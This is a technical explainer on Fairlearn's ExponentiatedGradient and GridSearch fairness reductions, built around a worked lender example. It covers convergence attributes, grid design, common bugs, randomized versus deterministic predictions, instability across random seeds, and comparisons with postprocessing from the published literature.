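In that version of the code, a run that reaches max_iter without converging ends without a warning, and predict works as usual. The user therefore has to check the fitted object to see whether the run converged.

- `best_gap_` is the stopping gap of the returned mixture. If it is larger than nu, the run did not converge.
- `last_iter_` and `best_iter_` are the last round and the round that produced the returned mixture. Both count from zero, so a value of 49 for `last_iter_` means the run used all 50 rounds.
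- `predictors_` and `weights_` are the trained models and their probabilities. Many of the probabilities may be zero.
- `n_oracle_calls_` counts the calls to the base classifier, and `oracle_execution_times_` records how long each one took. The count is higher than the number of rounds because the stopping test trains models too.
- `lambda_vecs_` contains the multipliers.

Failing to converge isn't always serious. If `best_gap_` is 0.03, the mixture's error rate on the training data could be up to 6 percentage points above the best possible, or it could be optimal. The usual response is to raise `max_iter` and see whether the error rate or the disparity changes. If neither does, the stopping test was probably stricter than necessary.

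### GridSearch

GridSearch replaces the game with a fixed list of multiplier settings. For each setting, it relabels and reweights the data as ExponentiatedGradient does and trains one model. It then returns one of these models, which always gives the same prediction for the same input. If the base classifier can produce scores, so can the returned model.

According to Fairlearn's reference page, the grid has 10 settings by default (grid_size) and runs from −2 to 2 (grid_limit). A user can shift it with grid_offset or replace it with an explicit list through the grid argument. The only selection rule, "tradeoff_optimization", picks the model with the lowest value of

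(1 − w) × error rate + w × largest constraint value

where w is the constraint_weight argument, 0.5 by default.

Suppose the lender tries eleven evenly spaced settings from −2 to 2. When the two groups are the same size, each setting equals the penalty added for approving someone in group A.

| Settings | Model | Error rate | Largest constraint value | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 (six settings) | North only | 32% | 0.25 | 0.285 |
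| 0.4 to 1.2 (three settings) | Everyone | 35% | 0 | 0.175 |
| 1.6 and 2 | South only | 68% | 0.25 | 0.465 |

GridSearch returns the approve-everyone model, or the North-only model if the lender lowers constraint_weight below about 0.11. Changing the weight or using a finer grid will not produce the 10-point gap the lender was willing to accept, because no single model has that gap.

The `difference_bound` isn't used in this calculation. Fairlearn's user guide notes that the constraint values don't depend on the bound, and in an older copy of Fairlearn's *grid_search.py*, neither the training weights nor the selection rule uses it. Changing the bound from 0.01 to 0.10 therefore doesn't change the selected model. A user with a specific tolerance has to apply it afterwards, by discarding the models in `predictors_` that exceed it on held-out data and taking the most accurate of the rest. Fairlearn's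 *GridSearch with Census Data* likewise trains 31 models and extracts all of them instead of relying on the automatic choice.

The default weight works particularly badly when positive outcomes are rare. If 2% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing has an error rate of 2% and no disparity in selection rates, so its score is 0.010. A useful model with an error rate of 1.5% and a largest constraint value of 0.01 has a score of 0.0125. If both are in the grid, the rule selects the model that flags nothing because its score is lower.

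### How many dimensions the grid needs

Demographic parity with two groups has four constraints and therefore four multipliers, but two simplifications make it possible to vary only one number in the grid.

Training depends only on each group's net multiplier λₐ, which leaves two numbers. The fairness part of the Lagrangian is

Σₐ λₐ (rₐ − r)

where rₐ is the selection rate of group a and r is the overall rate, which equals Σₐ pₐ rₐ if pₐ is the group's share of the records.

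Now suppose every net multiplier is the same multiple of its group's share, λₐ = c pₐ. The sum becomes

c Σₐ pₐ rₐ − c r Σₐ pₐ = c r − c r = 0

Adding such a set of multipliers doesn't change training, so a chosen group's multiplier can always be set to zero this way. With k groups, that leaves k − 1 multipliers. The constraints have the same redundancy, since if every group but one has exactly the overall rate, the last group must have it too.

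Equalized odds has one set of constraints for people with positive outcomes and another for people with negative outcomes. The argument applies to each set, which gives 2(k − 1) dimensions.

| Criterion and number of groups | Multipliers | Net multipliers | Grid dimensions | Models with 10 values per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, 2 groups | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Equalized odds, 2 groups | 8 | 4 | 2 | 100 |
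| Demographic parity, 4 groups | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Equalized odds, 4 groups | 16 | 8 | 6 | 1,000,000 |

Each value of a control feature adds another set of constraints, so demographic parity for two groups within three income bands also needs three dimensions. With a ratio bound below 1, the terms no longer cancel and this count of dimensions doesn't apply.

GridSearch's default of 10 models is adequate for one dimension at best. In six dimensions, trying one positive and one negative value of each multiplier, with the others at zero, already takes 12 models. *Grid Search*, from the documentation of another open-source toolkit, Holistic AI, recommends the method when there are few constraints, such as demographic parity or equalized odds with two groups. In AIF360's demonstration, ExponentiatedGradient called the base classifier 29 times for equalized odds across four groups.

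Even a one-dimensional grid can be too coarse if the groups differ in size. Suppose one group has 10% of the records, and the grid varies that group's multiplier λ while the other stays at zero. Each row in the small group then gets an adjustment of λ/0.1 − λ = 9λ, so settings of λ that are 0.4 apart produce adjustments 3.6 apart. But an adjustment above 1 turns every positive label in the small group negative, and one below −1 turns every negative label positive. Milder adjustments require λ to be between −0.11 and 0.11, where the grid's only setting is zero. Reducing `grid_limit` to 0.2 would reduce the steps between adjustments to 0.36. If the grid varied the larger group's multiplier instead, the small group's adjustment would be just −λ, and the default range would be reasonable.

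### Failures and their fixes

Both methods need a base classifier that accepts sample weights. Scikit-learn's Pipeline, which chains preparation steps such as scaling with a final learner, raises an error if it receives a plain `sample_weight` argument, so the user has to name the step that should get the weights. If the learner's step is called "classifier", the user sets `sample_weight_name` to `classifier__sample_weight`, with two underscores. Both methods have had the `sample_weight_name` argument since Fairlearn 0.5.0.

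Some learners, such as scikit-learn's k-nearest neighbors, don't accept weights at all, so renaming the argument won't help. A user can write a small wrapper that draws rows at random in proportion to their weights and trains on the sample, though this adds some noise to each round.

Steps that change the number of rows cause a different error. In *mitigation for imblearn pipelines*, a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow, a user's pipeline included ADASYN, which adds synthetic rows to the rarer class. The classifier received 4,834 weights for 6,967 rows, and training stopped. Ben Reiniger, who said he wasn't very familiar with Fairlearn, suggested wrapping only the classifier step in ExponentiatedGradient, after the resampling. The number of weights would then match the number of rows, but the reduction would need a group for each of the 6,967 rows, and the synthetic rows don't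 represent real people. It is probably simpler to leave out the resampling and use the objective's costs to make mistakes on the rarer class count more.

The same pipeline also used a random forest to choose features. In each round, Fairlearn refits the whole pipeline on relabeled outcomes but passes the weights only to the classifier. When the multipliers are large, the new labels may mostly reflect group membership, and the random forest would choose the features that best predict the group. Any preparation step that uses the outcomes is therefore safer outside the reduction.

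Relabeling can also leave every row with the same label, which many learners do not accept as training data. Since version 0.4.6, Fairlearn has handled this case by substituting a classifier that always predicts that label. The attribute `n_oracle_calls_dummy_returned_` counts how often this happened during an ExponentiatedGradient run.

Equalized odds requires at least one record for each combination of group and outcome. If nobody in a group defaulted, its false positive rate is zero divided by zero, so it can't be constrained. Counting the records in each combination before training reveals any that are missing. The user can then merge groups, collect more data or constrain only the true positive rate.

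Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists several bugs that still affect anyone with an old version. One is that, before version 0.8.0, GridSearch could fail with a KeyError when a user supplied a custom grid. The older code stored each model's constraint values under the column name from the user's grid but looked them up by position (0, 1, 2 and so on), so names such as "low" and "high" caused the error. Integers in the wrong order would have been worse, because the selection rule could have paired one model's error rate with another model's disparity without any error message. Users who can't upgrade can avoid both problems by numbering the columns in order from zero.

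Another bug affected users who specified several sensitive features. Fairlearn combined the features' values into one text label per group and cut off long labels, so it could treat two groups as one if their labels began the same way. The constraint would then not have limited any disparity between them. The developers fixed this in 2021, before version 0.7.0.

Version 0.9.0 added support for saving fitted reductions with pickle, Python's standard way of writing objects to disk. It also sped up ExponentiatedGradient for simple learners by replacing some of its calculations with matrix multiplication.

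Long runs give little sign of progress. In *Show progress during unfairness mitigation*, an issue on Fairlearn's tracker, one commenter recommended setting Python's logger to "debug", and another replied that it was impossible to keep count of the rounds that way. The debug messages are more useful for diagnosis because they include the step size, stopping gap, error rate and largest constraint value in each round.

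### Wrappers in other packages

AIF360's wrapper for ExponentiatedGradient has the same defaults as Fairlearn's version, but the user names the sensitive columns in the prot_attr argument, and the wrapper removes them from the inputs unless drop_prot_attr is set to False. It also accepts the constraint as a string such as "EqualizedOdds". The string can't specify a tolerance, so a user who wants to choose one has to pass a Fairlearn constraint object. AIF360 also wraps GridSearch.

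Microsoft's ML.NET, a machine learning library for C# and related languages, has its own code for the constraints, which is modeled on Fairlearn's according to *Reductions\UtilityParity.cs*. The code in *AutoML\AutoMLExperimentExtension.cs* connects the grid search to the library's tool for tuning models automatically. The search covers a positive and a negative multiplier for every group, according to *Reductions\Utilities.cs*, so with three groups it searches over six numbers, although two would be enough for demographic parity. The search's default limit is 10, five times Fairlearn's.

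## Random predictions and unstable individual decisions

A reduction constrains group averages, so two people with identical records can still get different decisions. One cause is that a randomized classifier makes random draws, so it can approve an application one day and reject the same application the next. Another is that training depends on the random seed and on which records are in the sample. A second training run can match the first in accuracy and disparity but decide differently about many individuals.

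### Random draws within one trained classifier

Suppose a run returns three models with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third select a particular applicant. The applicant's chance of selection is 0.5 + 0.2 = 70%. Two independent draws disagree if one selects and the other rejects, in either order, which happens

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of the time. In general the figure is 2p(1 − p), where p is the applicant's selection probability. It is zero when all the models agree and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5.

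The lender's mixture approves everyone in the North and gives each of the 90 people in the South an 80% chance of approval, so two random draws for the same southern applicant give different decisions 32% of the time. Since 70% of group B and 20% of group A live in the South, most of the people whose loans depend on the draw belong to group B.

Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient draws a model separately for each row of data, so two southern applicants in the same batch can get different decisions. But separate draws keep the groups' approval rates fairly steady. For 200 applicants like those in the records, the gap in approval rates averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the lender drew one model for the whole batch, the gap would still average 10 points, but each batch would have either no gap, with probability 0.8, or a 50-point gap, with probability 0.2.

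A user can calculate each applicant's p by applying every model in `predictors_` and adding up the `weights_` of those that select the applicant. Counting the values strictly between 0 and 1 gives the number of applicants whose decision depends on the random draw, which the usual accuracy and disparity figures don't include.

### What randomization gains

Random predictions can be justified because they can satisfy a fairness criterion with fewer errors than deterministic ones. An older Fairlearn user guide justifies them on the grounds that many definitions of fairness require them, which is too strong because approving everyone satisfies demographic parity without any randomness.

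Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example with eight people. Group A has four people with identical features, three of whom have a positive outcome. Group D also has four people. Two of them share group A's features, and one of those two has a positive outcome. The other two have different features and negative outcomes. A deterministic classifier must treat everyone in group A alike, so under demographic parity it selects all eight people or none, and either way it makes four errors. A randomized classifier can select each member of group A with probability 1/2 and always select the two people in group D who share group A's features. Both selection rates are then 50%, and the expected number of errors is three.

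They also prove that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity needs to randomize at no more than one score level per group, where the score is a person's true probability of a positive outcome. It selects everyone above that level and rejects everyone below it. If few people share a score, few decisions are random. The result assumes that the true probabilities are known and that the classifier may use group membership. A reduction needs neither, but its mixture randomizes for everyone who receives different predictions from its models, which may be many more people.

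Some philosophers also make a moral argument for choosing at random among equally good models. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Creel and Hellman's concern that if every employer buys the same screening software, an applicant can lose every opportunity because of one arbitrary choice of model.

### Objections to random decisions

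The obvious objection to random predictions is that people with the same record deserve the same answer. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) adds that random classifiers are hard to debug and test, and that people can exploit them by trying again. If a random spam filter stops each message 99% of the time, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A southern loan applicant allowed to apply twice has a 96% chance of at least one approval.

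Random decisions are also hard to explain. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a denial, but the true reason for rejecting a southern applicant would be that the classifier rejected them at random while approving most people with the same record. Appeals have a similar problem, because running the classifier again could reverse the decision without any new information, and finding that an identical applicant got a loan would not show that the denial was a mistake.

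Meyer and colleagues surveyed members of the public recruited online about cases where two equally good models disagree about someone. Of six ways to settle the disagreement, respondents most often preferred to let a human expert decide, and they liked a random choice least. Respondents judged randomness as a way to break ties, not to narrow a gap between groups, so the survey is only indirect evidence about reductions. Human review would also require the lender's staff to decide all 90 southern cases, and the constraint would not cover their decisions.

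### Fixing the seed

Setting `random_state` in `predict` helps with testing and audits, but the output repeats only for the same data in the same order. Seeding the base classifier is not enough. Narla found this with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which can also make random predictions. Its results differed between otherwise identical runs even though all three underlying learners had fixed seeds. Passing the seed to each of the 22 `predict` calls fixed this.

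Decisions are still arbitrary with a fixed seed, because the random number an applicant gets depends on their row in the file. Sorting the file differently can change who gets a loan. The problem is worse if the lender processes applications one at a time and passes `random_state=0` on every call. Each call restarts the same random sequence, so every applicant gets the same draw. The lender then always approves applicants from the South or always rejects them, and the gap between groups stays at zero or 50 points. A live system should seed the generator once and keep drawing from it, or record each decision and return it if the same person applies again.

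### Thresholding the averaged prediction

Another remedy is to select everyone whose selection probability exceeds 1/2. The same person then always gets the same answer, and people with similar probabilities usually do too. But the constraint may no longer hold. Cotter and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that selects everyone with probability 0.51, where thresholding raises the selection rate from 51% to 100%.

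They prove that thresholding can change a group's rate by at most the average of min(p, 1 − p) over that group. For the lender's group B, this limit is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 points, and thresholding reaches it by raising the approval rate from 86% to 100%. Group A's rate rises from 96% to 100%, so the gap happens to close. With a tolerance of 30 points instead of 10, the best mixture approves the South only 40% of the time. Thresholding then rejects everyone there, so the gap grows from 30 points to 50.

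The bound also suggests that thresholding is safe when nearly all selection probabilities in every group are close to 0 or 1, because little can change. The user should still measure the disparity of the thresholded classifier, because it differs from the one the reduction returned.

### Deterministic classifiers that imitate the draw

Hashing replaces the random number with one calculated from the applicant's features. The classifier selects the applicant if p is at least as large as that number. Identical records always get the same decision. Across many different records the numbers look random, so the group rates stay close to those of the original mixture.

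This works only if the records differ. The lender's model uses only the district, so every southern applicant gets the same number. No deterministic rule based on district alone can reproduce the mixture, since any such rule changes group B's approval rate by at least 14 points. The lender could include a permanent customer number in the hash, which amounts to making one random draw for each person.

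Cotter and colleagues also propose "variable binning" for mixtures of a few models. It groups people into clusters, orders each cluster by a score, and gives each model a block of people proportional in size to the model's probability, so neighbors within a block get the same model. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first model classifies the first half of each cluster, the second the next 30%, and the third the rest.

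They compared the methods on mixtures of three to five linear models. The mixtures came from a different solver than Fairlearn's but have the same form. The constraints kept a protected group's true positive rates close to the overall rates at four chosen false positive rates. The table shows how much the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate changed on test data after each conversion, using the largest change at any of the four points, in percentage points.

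| Data set | Thresholding | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Law School | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Adult | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wikipedia comments | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Business matching | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Thresholding caused serious problems only on the Law School dataset, and on COMPAS it matched the randomized classifier more closely than hashing or binning did. It is therefore reasonable to try thresholding first and to use one of the other two if it works poorly.

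A drawback of hashing, not shown in the table, is that changing one minor detail on a form produces a new number and possibly a new decision. Nearly identical people can therefore get different decisions, and a persistent applicant can still try again. The paper's acknowledgments credit Nathan Srebro with the remark that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement.

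*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that in the worst case, hashing treats similar people about as inconsistently as a coin toss would. The paper's simplest alternative draws a single threshold r between 0 and 1 and selects everyone whose p is at least r. Two people can get different answers only if r falls between their selection probabilities, so people with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.72 have a 2% chance of being separated. But the group rates then depend on that one draw. The lender has a 20% chance of drawing an r above 0.8, which would leave the 50-point gap in place permanently.

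Wu and colleagues compromise by using a hash that usually gives similar applicants the same number and dissimilar applicants unrelated numbers. It keeps the group rates close to the original with high probability and loses only a little consistency between similar people. However, someone must first define "similar", and people disagree about what that means for loan applicants.

The user can also look for a single model. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* suggests fixing the multipliers at their final average and training once more, which may reduce accuracy somewhat or mildly violate the constraint. The violation can also be large. At the lender's solution, the North-only and approve-everyone models tie, so retraining there returns one of them, with a gap of either 50 points or zero. Picking the best model from the run has the same weakness. In Cotter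 and colleagues' experiments, the best single model violated the constraints much more than the mixture did.

### Different training runs, different people

Models with similar overall performance can give the same person different predictions, even without a fairness constraint. This is called predictive multiplicity. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates that it affects 44% of COMPAS test cases for linear models and 69.4% for decision trees.

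The lender's majority rule shows how chance variation in the sample can change decisions. In the South, 42 borrowers repaid and 48 defaulted. If four of the defaults had been repayments, the rule would have approved the South. With the same underlying repayment rate, roughly one sample in four would have a majority of repayments, which would reverse the decision for all 90 people. A constraint can make some decisions more stable. Under the 10-point constraint, a South borrower's chance of approval is 80% in the original sample and 100% in those other samples, instead of 0% and 100%.

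Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested how constraints affect multiplicity on real data. They used 50,000 records from ENEM, a Brazilian college entrance exam, to predict whether a student's humanities score was above the median, with race as the sensitive feature. They also used a survey of US high school students (HSLS) and the Adult income data. For each base classifier (random forest, gradient boosting and logistic regression), they trained ten models that differed only in the random seed. They then applied several mitigation methods to each model, including one reduction, AIF360's version of ExponentiatedGradient.

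They grouped the resulting models by accuracy and disparity and compared models within a group. They calculated the standard deviation of each student's score across seeds. A standard deviation near 0.5 means that about half the models give the student a score near 0 and the other half a score near 1.

On the Brazilian data, the fair models reduced the equalized-odds gap (the average of the true and false positive rate gaps) from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Although this is an excellent result by the usual measures, scores varied much more after the reduction for half of the students, and less for the steadier half. In the paper's opening example, also on student performance, about half of the students got consistent predictions across seeds, while for 20% the predictions were comparable to a coin flip.

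The pattern held for all three base classifiers, and the standard deviation reached 0.5 for the least stable students. On the US student data, reductions with strict and loose constraints had almost the same spread, and both differed from the unconstrained models. Another mitigation method, which the paper calls Leveraging, gave 90% of the Brazilian students the same prediction with every seed, so a constraint does not have to cause this much instability.

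Part of the increase could come from how the methods produce scores. A random forest gives graded scores, so the spread across seeds can be tiny even when the decision flips. A student might get 0.49 with one seed and 0.51 with another. The reduction averages yes-or-no predictions, and most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, the published version of the paper, Long, Hsu and colleagues therefore also compared the fair models with baselines whose scores they had converted to yes or no. Rounding did not explain the whole effect. Among students whose scores varied noticeably under either kind of model, the largest group had no spread under these baselines but a clearly positive spread, with a median of about 0.15, under the fair models.

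These figures describe selection probabilities, so they don't include the variation added by the random draw. Suppose half of all training runs give an applicant a selection probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. Two draws for that applicant disagree 42% of the time if they come from the same classifier, and 50% of the time if they come from separately trained classifiers. Fixing the seed of `predict` does not remove the differences between training runs.

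### Why a constraint can add equally good models

A fairness constraint may not reduce disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues show why with an example classifier that selects everyone whose single feature x exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0 is more accurate than any other, and its equalized-odds gap is 0.15. If the limit is 0.10, the threshold has to move, and it can move in either direction. The best permitted threshold below 0 and the best one above 0 have the same error rate and the same gap, so neither measure favors one over the other. Anyone whose x lies between them is selected under the lower threshold and rejected under the higher one.

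A randomized classifier could use each of the two thresholds half the time and still meet the limit with the same error rate. Predictions for people whose scores fall between them would then depend on a random draw instead of on the choice of threshold.

The paper also proves that equal accuracy across groups does not usefully limit how much models can disagree. If each model errs on a share ε of every group, m models can give conflicting predictions to a share mε of people, up to a maximum of everyone. For example, ten models with 10% error rates could each be wrong about a different tenth of each group, so everyone would get conflicting predictions. The proof constructs this worst case by choosing where each model errs, but real models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

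### Averaging over several seeds

Long and colleagues' remedy is to train several fair models with different seeds and average their scores. They prove that for any one person, two such averages of m models each differ by ν or more with a probability of at most

4 exp(−ν²m/2)

For 30 models, this limits the chance of a difference of 0.5 or more to about 9%. For a difference of 0.1, the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless. In the experiments, the averages stabilized with far fewer models than the bound suggests. When the reductions used random forests, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the US student data reduced the spread for the people with the least stable predictions to the level of ordinary random forests. The equalized-odds gap stayed low.

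Long and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that an averaged model still meets the constraint. With a reduction, any linear constraint that holds in every run still holds if the user draws predictions at random from the averaged probabilities, because each group's rates are then the averages of its rates in the separate runs. If the user thresholds the average instead, the predictions are no longer random, but the constraint may no longer hold, so the user has to measure the disparity again.

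The method also takes a lot of computation, since each of the 30 models requires a complete run of the reduction. If each run called the base classifier 29 times, as in AIF360's demonstration on the Adult data, 30 runs would need 870 calls.

### Seed variance in the disparity itself

The models that Long and colleagues compared had similar disparities, but in other settings the measured disparity changes with the random seed. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks 50 times on US census data and found that the equalized-odds gap varied widely while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, varied little. The variation persisted with three mitigation methods, none of them a reduction. Comparing methods on a single run each can therefore make one look best only because of its random seed.

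Ganesh and colleagues traced most of the variation to the order of the records during training. When they fixed the order and changed only the network's initial weights, the variation dropped sharply. Predictions for underrepresented groups changed the most and were most strongly influenced by the latest updates. Consecutive passes through the data within one run gave substantially different gaps between groups, so they suggest measuring the variation across passes as a substitute for repeated training that takes less computation.

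This explanation may not apply to a reduction around logistic regression, which has a single best solution for a given set of weights when the usual penalty on large coefficients is included. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) offers a comparison from a postprocessing pipeline built on logistic regression. Across 20 seeds and about 42,000 records, the group rates for gender and residency did not change, and the pipeline altered 706 predictions in the residency analysis every time. For age, it altered 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. The sample can still affect the results. Narla cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues in which the results of mitigation methods depended on how the data were split into training and test sets.

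Even a fixed model can give slightly different decisions on different hardware. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only the arithmetic used to run models. A faster, less precise setting flipped 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, often for different people. None of the main audit verdicts changed. Compressing models for deployment had larger effects and changed some verdicts, but only where the result was already within sampling error of the pass mark.

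Neither of these 2026 studies tested a reduction, so Long and colleagues' experiments are still the most direct evidence on how reductions behave across seeds. A user can run the same check by repeating the reduction with ten seeds, then on ten resampled versions of the training data, and recording how much each person's selection probability changes.

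## Accuracy and computing cost compared with other methods

The reduction retrains the base classifier many times, which is worthwhile only if it results in fewer errors than separate thresholds for each group at the same disparity, or offers something that thresholds can't. In the first experiments, the reduction did slightly better. In a much larger later comparison, thresholds on an accurate model did at least as well, provided they could use group membership.

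### How to read an accuracy-disparity frontier

An accuracy-disparity frontier shows the best accuracy a method reaches at each level of group disparity. To draw one, an analyst trains classifiers at many tolerances, plots each one's error rate and disparity on test data, and drops any classifier if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. One method is better than another wherever its frontier has a lower error rate at the same disparity.

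The frontier for the lender's reduction is a straight line from the North-only model (32% errors and a 50-point gap in selection rates) to the approve-everyone model (35% errors and no gap). Each 10-point cut in the gap therefore adds 0.6 points to the error rate.

Group thresholds have a different frontier because they can treat the two groups differently within a district. The best ones approve everyone in group A, everyone in the North, and as many of group B's southern applicants as the limit requires, which is six in seven for a 10-point limit.

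| Largest gap allowed | Error rate, reduction using district only | Error rate, thresholds using district and group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 35% | 35% |
| 10 points | 34.4% | 34.3% |
| 50 points | 32% | 31.4% |
| 70 points | 32% | 30% |

The thresholds do better only because they use group membership. If the lender adds it to the base classifier's inputs, the reduction's frontier becomes identical to the last column.

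Published comparisons often show each method as a single point. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies two mistakes that result. One is comparing methods at different levels of disparity. Analysts usually run postprocessing at exact parity, where the lender's error rate is 35%. A reduction that allows a 10-point disparity has an error rate of 34.4%, so it looks more accurate, but postprocessing with the same allowance would have an error rate of 34.3%.

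The other mistake is to compare methods that use different base models. If a reduction trains boosted trees and the thresholding method uses scores from logistic regression, the difference in results may be due entirely to the base models.

The 2018 experiments measured disparity as how far a group's rate was from the overall rate, while Cruz and Hardt used the largest gap between any two groups, which can be twice as large. Results from the two papers therefore can't go on the same plot.

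### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested ExponentiatedGradient on four data sets, using logistic regression and boosted trees as base classifiers.

| Data set | Records | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or four combinations of gender and race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | White and Black defendants |
| Law School | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | White and Black students |
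| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" compared the reduction method with ordinary training and three other methods. The postprocessing method, published by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro in 2016, adjusts a model's scores to remove all disparity on the training records. The other two methods, reweighting and relabeling, came from Kamiran and Calders and applied only to demographic parity. Reweighting gives each record a fixed weight so that group and outcome are no longer statistically related. Relabeling trains a classifier, changes the labels of records near its decision boundary until the disparity is gone, and trains again.

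The reduction ran at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and on the test data it matched or beat the other methods, within statistical uncertainty. Relabeling often fell short of the best tradeoffs between accuracy and disparity. Reweighting usually achieved one of these tradeoffs, but often left substantial disparity. Postprocessing reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reduction did at a similar disparity. Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where the relative increase in errors was largest.

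Postprocessing ran only at exact parity, so it appears as a single point in each comparison. The experiments can't show whether looser thresholds would have matched the reduction elsewhere on the frontier. Agarwal and colleagues also included the sensitive feature among the inputs for every method. This made the comparison fairer, but it didn't test one of the reduction's main advantages, that the finished model can work without the feature.

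### Unprocessing a constrained model

Cruz and Hardt use a method they call "unprocessing" to compare models trained with and without a fairness constraint on equal terms. It takes a constrained model's scores and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, with no limit on disparity. The result shows how well the scores can still predict the outcome once the constraint is removed.

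The lender's mixture approves northern applicants with probability 1 and southern applicants with probability 0.8. Used as scores, these probabilities still rank northern applicants above southern ones. With a threshold below 0.8 for group A and one above 0.8 for group B, the lender approves all of group A and only the northern members of group B. The error rate falls from 34.4% to 30%, the same as for an unconstrained majority rule that uses both district and group. The approve-everyone model gives all applicants the same score, so its scores contain no information about the district, and no choice of thresholds gets its error rate below 35%.

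After unprocessing, an analyst can apply postprocessing to the same scores at any tolerance. This requires a method for approximate equalized odds. Popular packages lacked one at the time, so Cruz and Hardt wrote their own and released it as the Python package error-parity.

Their method starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives any point on the line between them, so each group's options form a convex region. A linear program then picks one point per group to minimize

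p₀ × FPR + p₁ × (1 − TPR)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of people with negative and positive outcomes, and FPR and TPR are the overall false and true positive rates. The constraint is that no two groups' true positive rates, and no two groups' false positive rates, may differ by more than the tolerance.

Exact parity requires all groups to have the same true positive and false positive rates, which can leave every group but one below its own best accuracy. The method equalizes these rates by randomizing some of the groups' predictions. Allowing a small difference in rates can make randomization unnecessary, as in an example plotted by Cruz and Hardt with a tolerance of 0.05.

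### The comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five tasks from the American Community Survey, predicting income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. They ran each task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, which gave ten settings. The eleventh was a medical survey with about 49,000 records and three groups.

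In each setting, they trained 20 kinds of model 50 times each, with randomly chosen hyperparameters such as the number of trees. Four kinds were unconstrained: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The rest were FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into boosting, and combinations of the four learners with one of two preprocessing methods or one of Fairlearn's two reductions. That made 1,000 models per setting and 11,000 in total.

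The procedure had four steps.

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set and select the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring disparity.
3. Apply postprocessing to that model's scores on the validation set, at tolerances 0.01 apart.
4. Measure accuracy and disparity on a separate test set, both for these versions and for the 1,000 original models.

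In all 11 settings, the most accurate model, once postprocessed, matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. If anything, the design favored the competing methods, because Cruz and Hardt chose the model to postprocess before looking at the test data, while among 1,000 competing models a few will do well on a test set by luck.

Among the methods that act before or during training, ExponentiatedGradient and FairGBM gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and disparity with boosted trees as the base learner. Neither was consistently better. The preprocessing methods did much worse, and one of them, which learns a new representation of the data, reduced disparity only with a large loss of accuracy.

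The most accurate model always used boosted trees, but it was sometimes trained with a fairness method. In the four-group settings, that method was GridSearch for predicting moves and CorrelationRemover for two other tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes have done better because they used far more computing time. These models produced better scores, which postprocessing could then use at any tolerance.

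On the income task, models trained with ExponentiatedGradient had about the same accuracy and disparity after unprocessing as models trained without constraints. The constraint had therefore barely worsened the scores, and it hadn't improved them. A user could have trained an unconstrained model and chosen the disparity tolerance later.

The 11 settings offer limited variety because ten of them use the same survey. With two groups, the selected models for moving house and employment had gaps below 0.01 without any mitigation, so those two settings are of little use for telling good methods from bad ones. The income task is more informative, with a gap of 0.38 across four groups and 0.16 across two. The medical survey gave wide confidence intervals, so a modest advantage for another method could have gone unnoticed.

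### Why thresholds can be enough

Cruz and Hardt point out that their result was expected from earlier theory. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, postprocessing those scores is close to optimal among all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for perfect scores. Let R be the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about a person, including their group. Let h be the probability that some classifier selects that person. Per member of group a, the expected numbers of true and false positives are

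E[h × R ∣ A = a]  and  E[h × (1 − R) ∣ A = a]

A group's true positive and false positive rates depend only on how often the classifier selects its members at each value of R. A rule that uses only R and group membership can therefore match any classifier's rates. Among such rules, selecting the people whose R is above a threshold gives the most true positives for a given number of false positives. Choosing at random between thresholds covers the remaining useful combinations of rates.

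The argument also holds for demographic parity, because a group's selection rate is the average of h and so depends only on how often the classifier selects people at each value of R. However, Cruz and Hardt's experiments covered only equalized odds.

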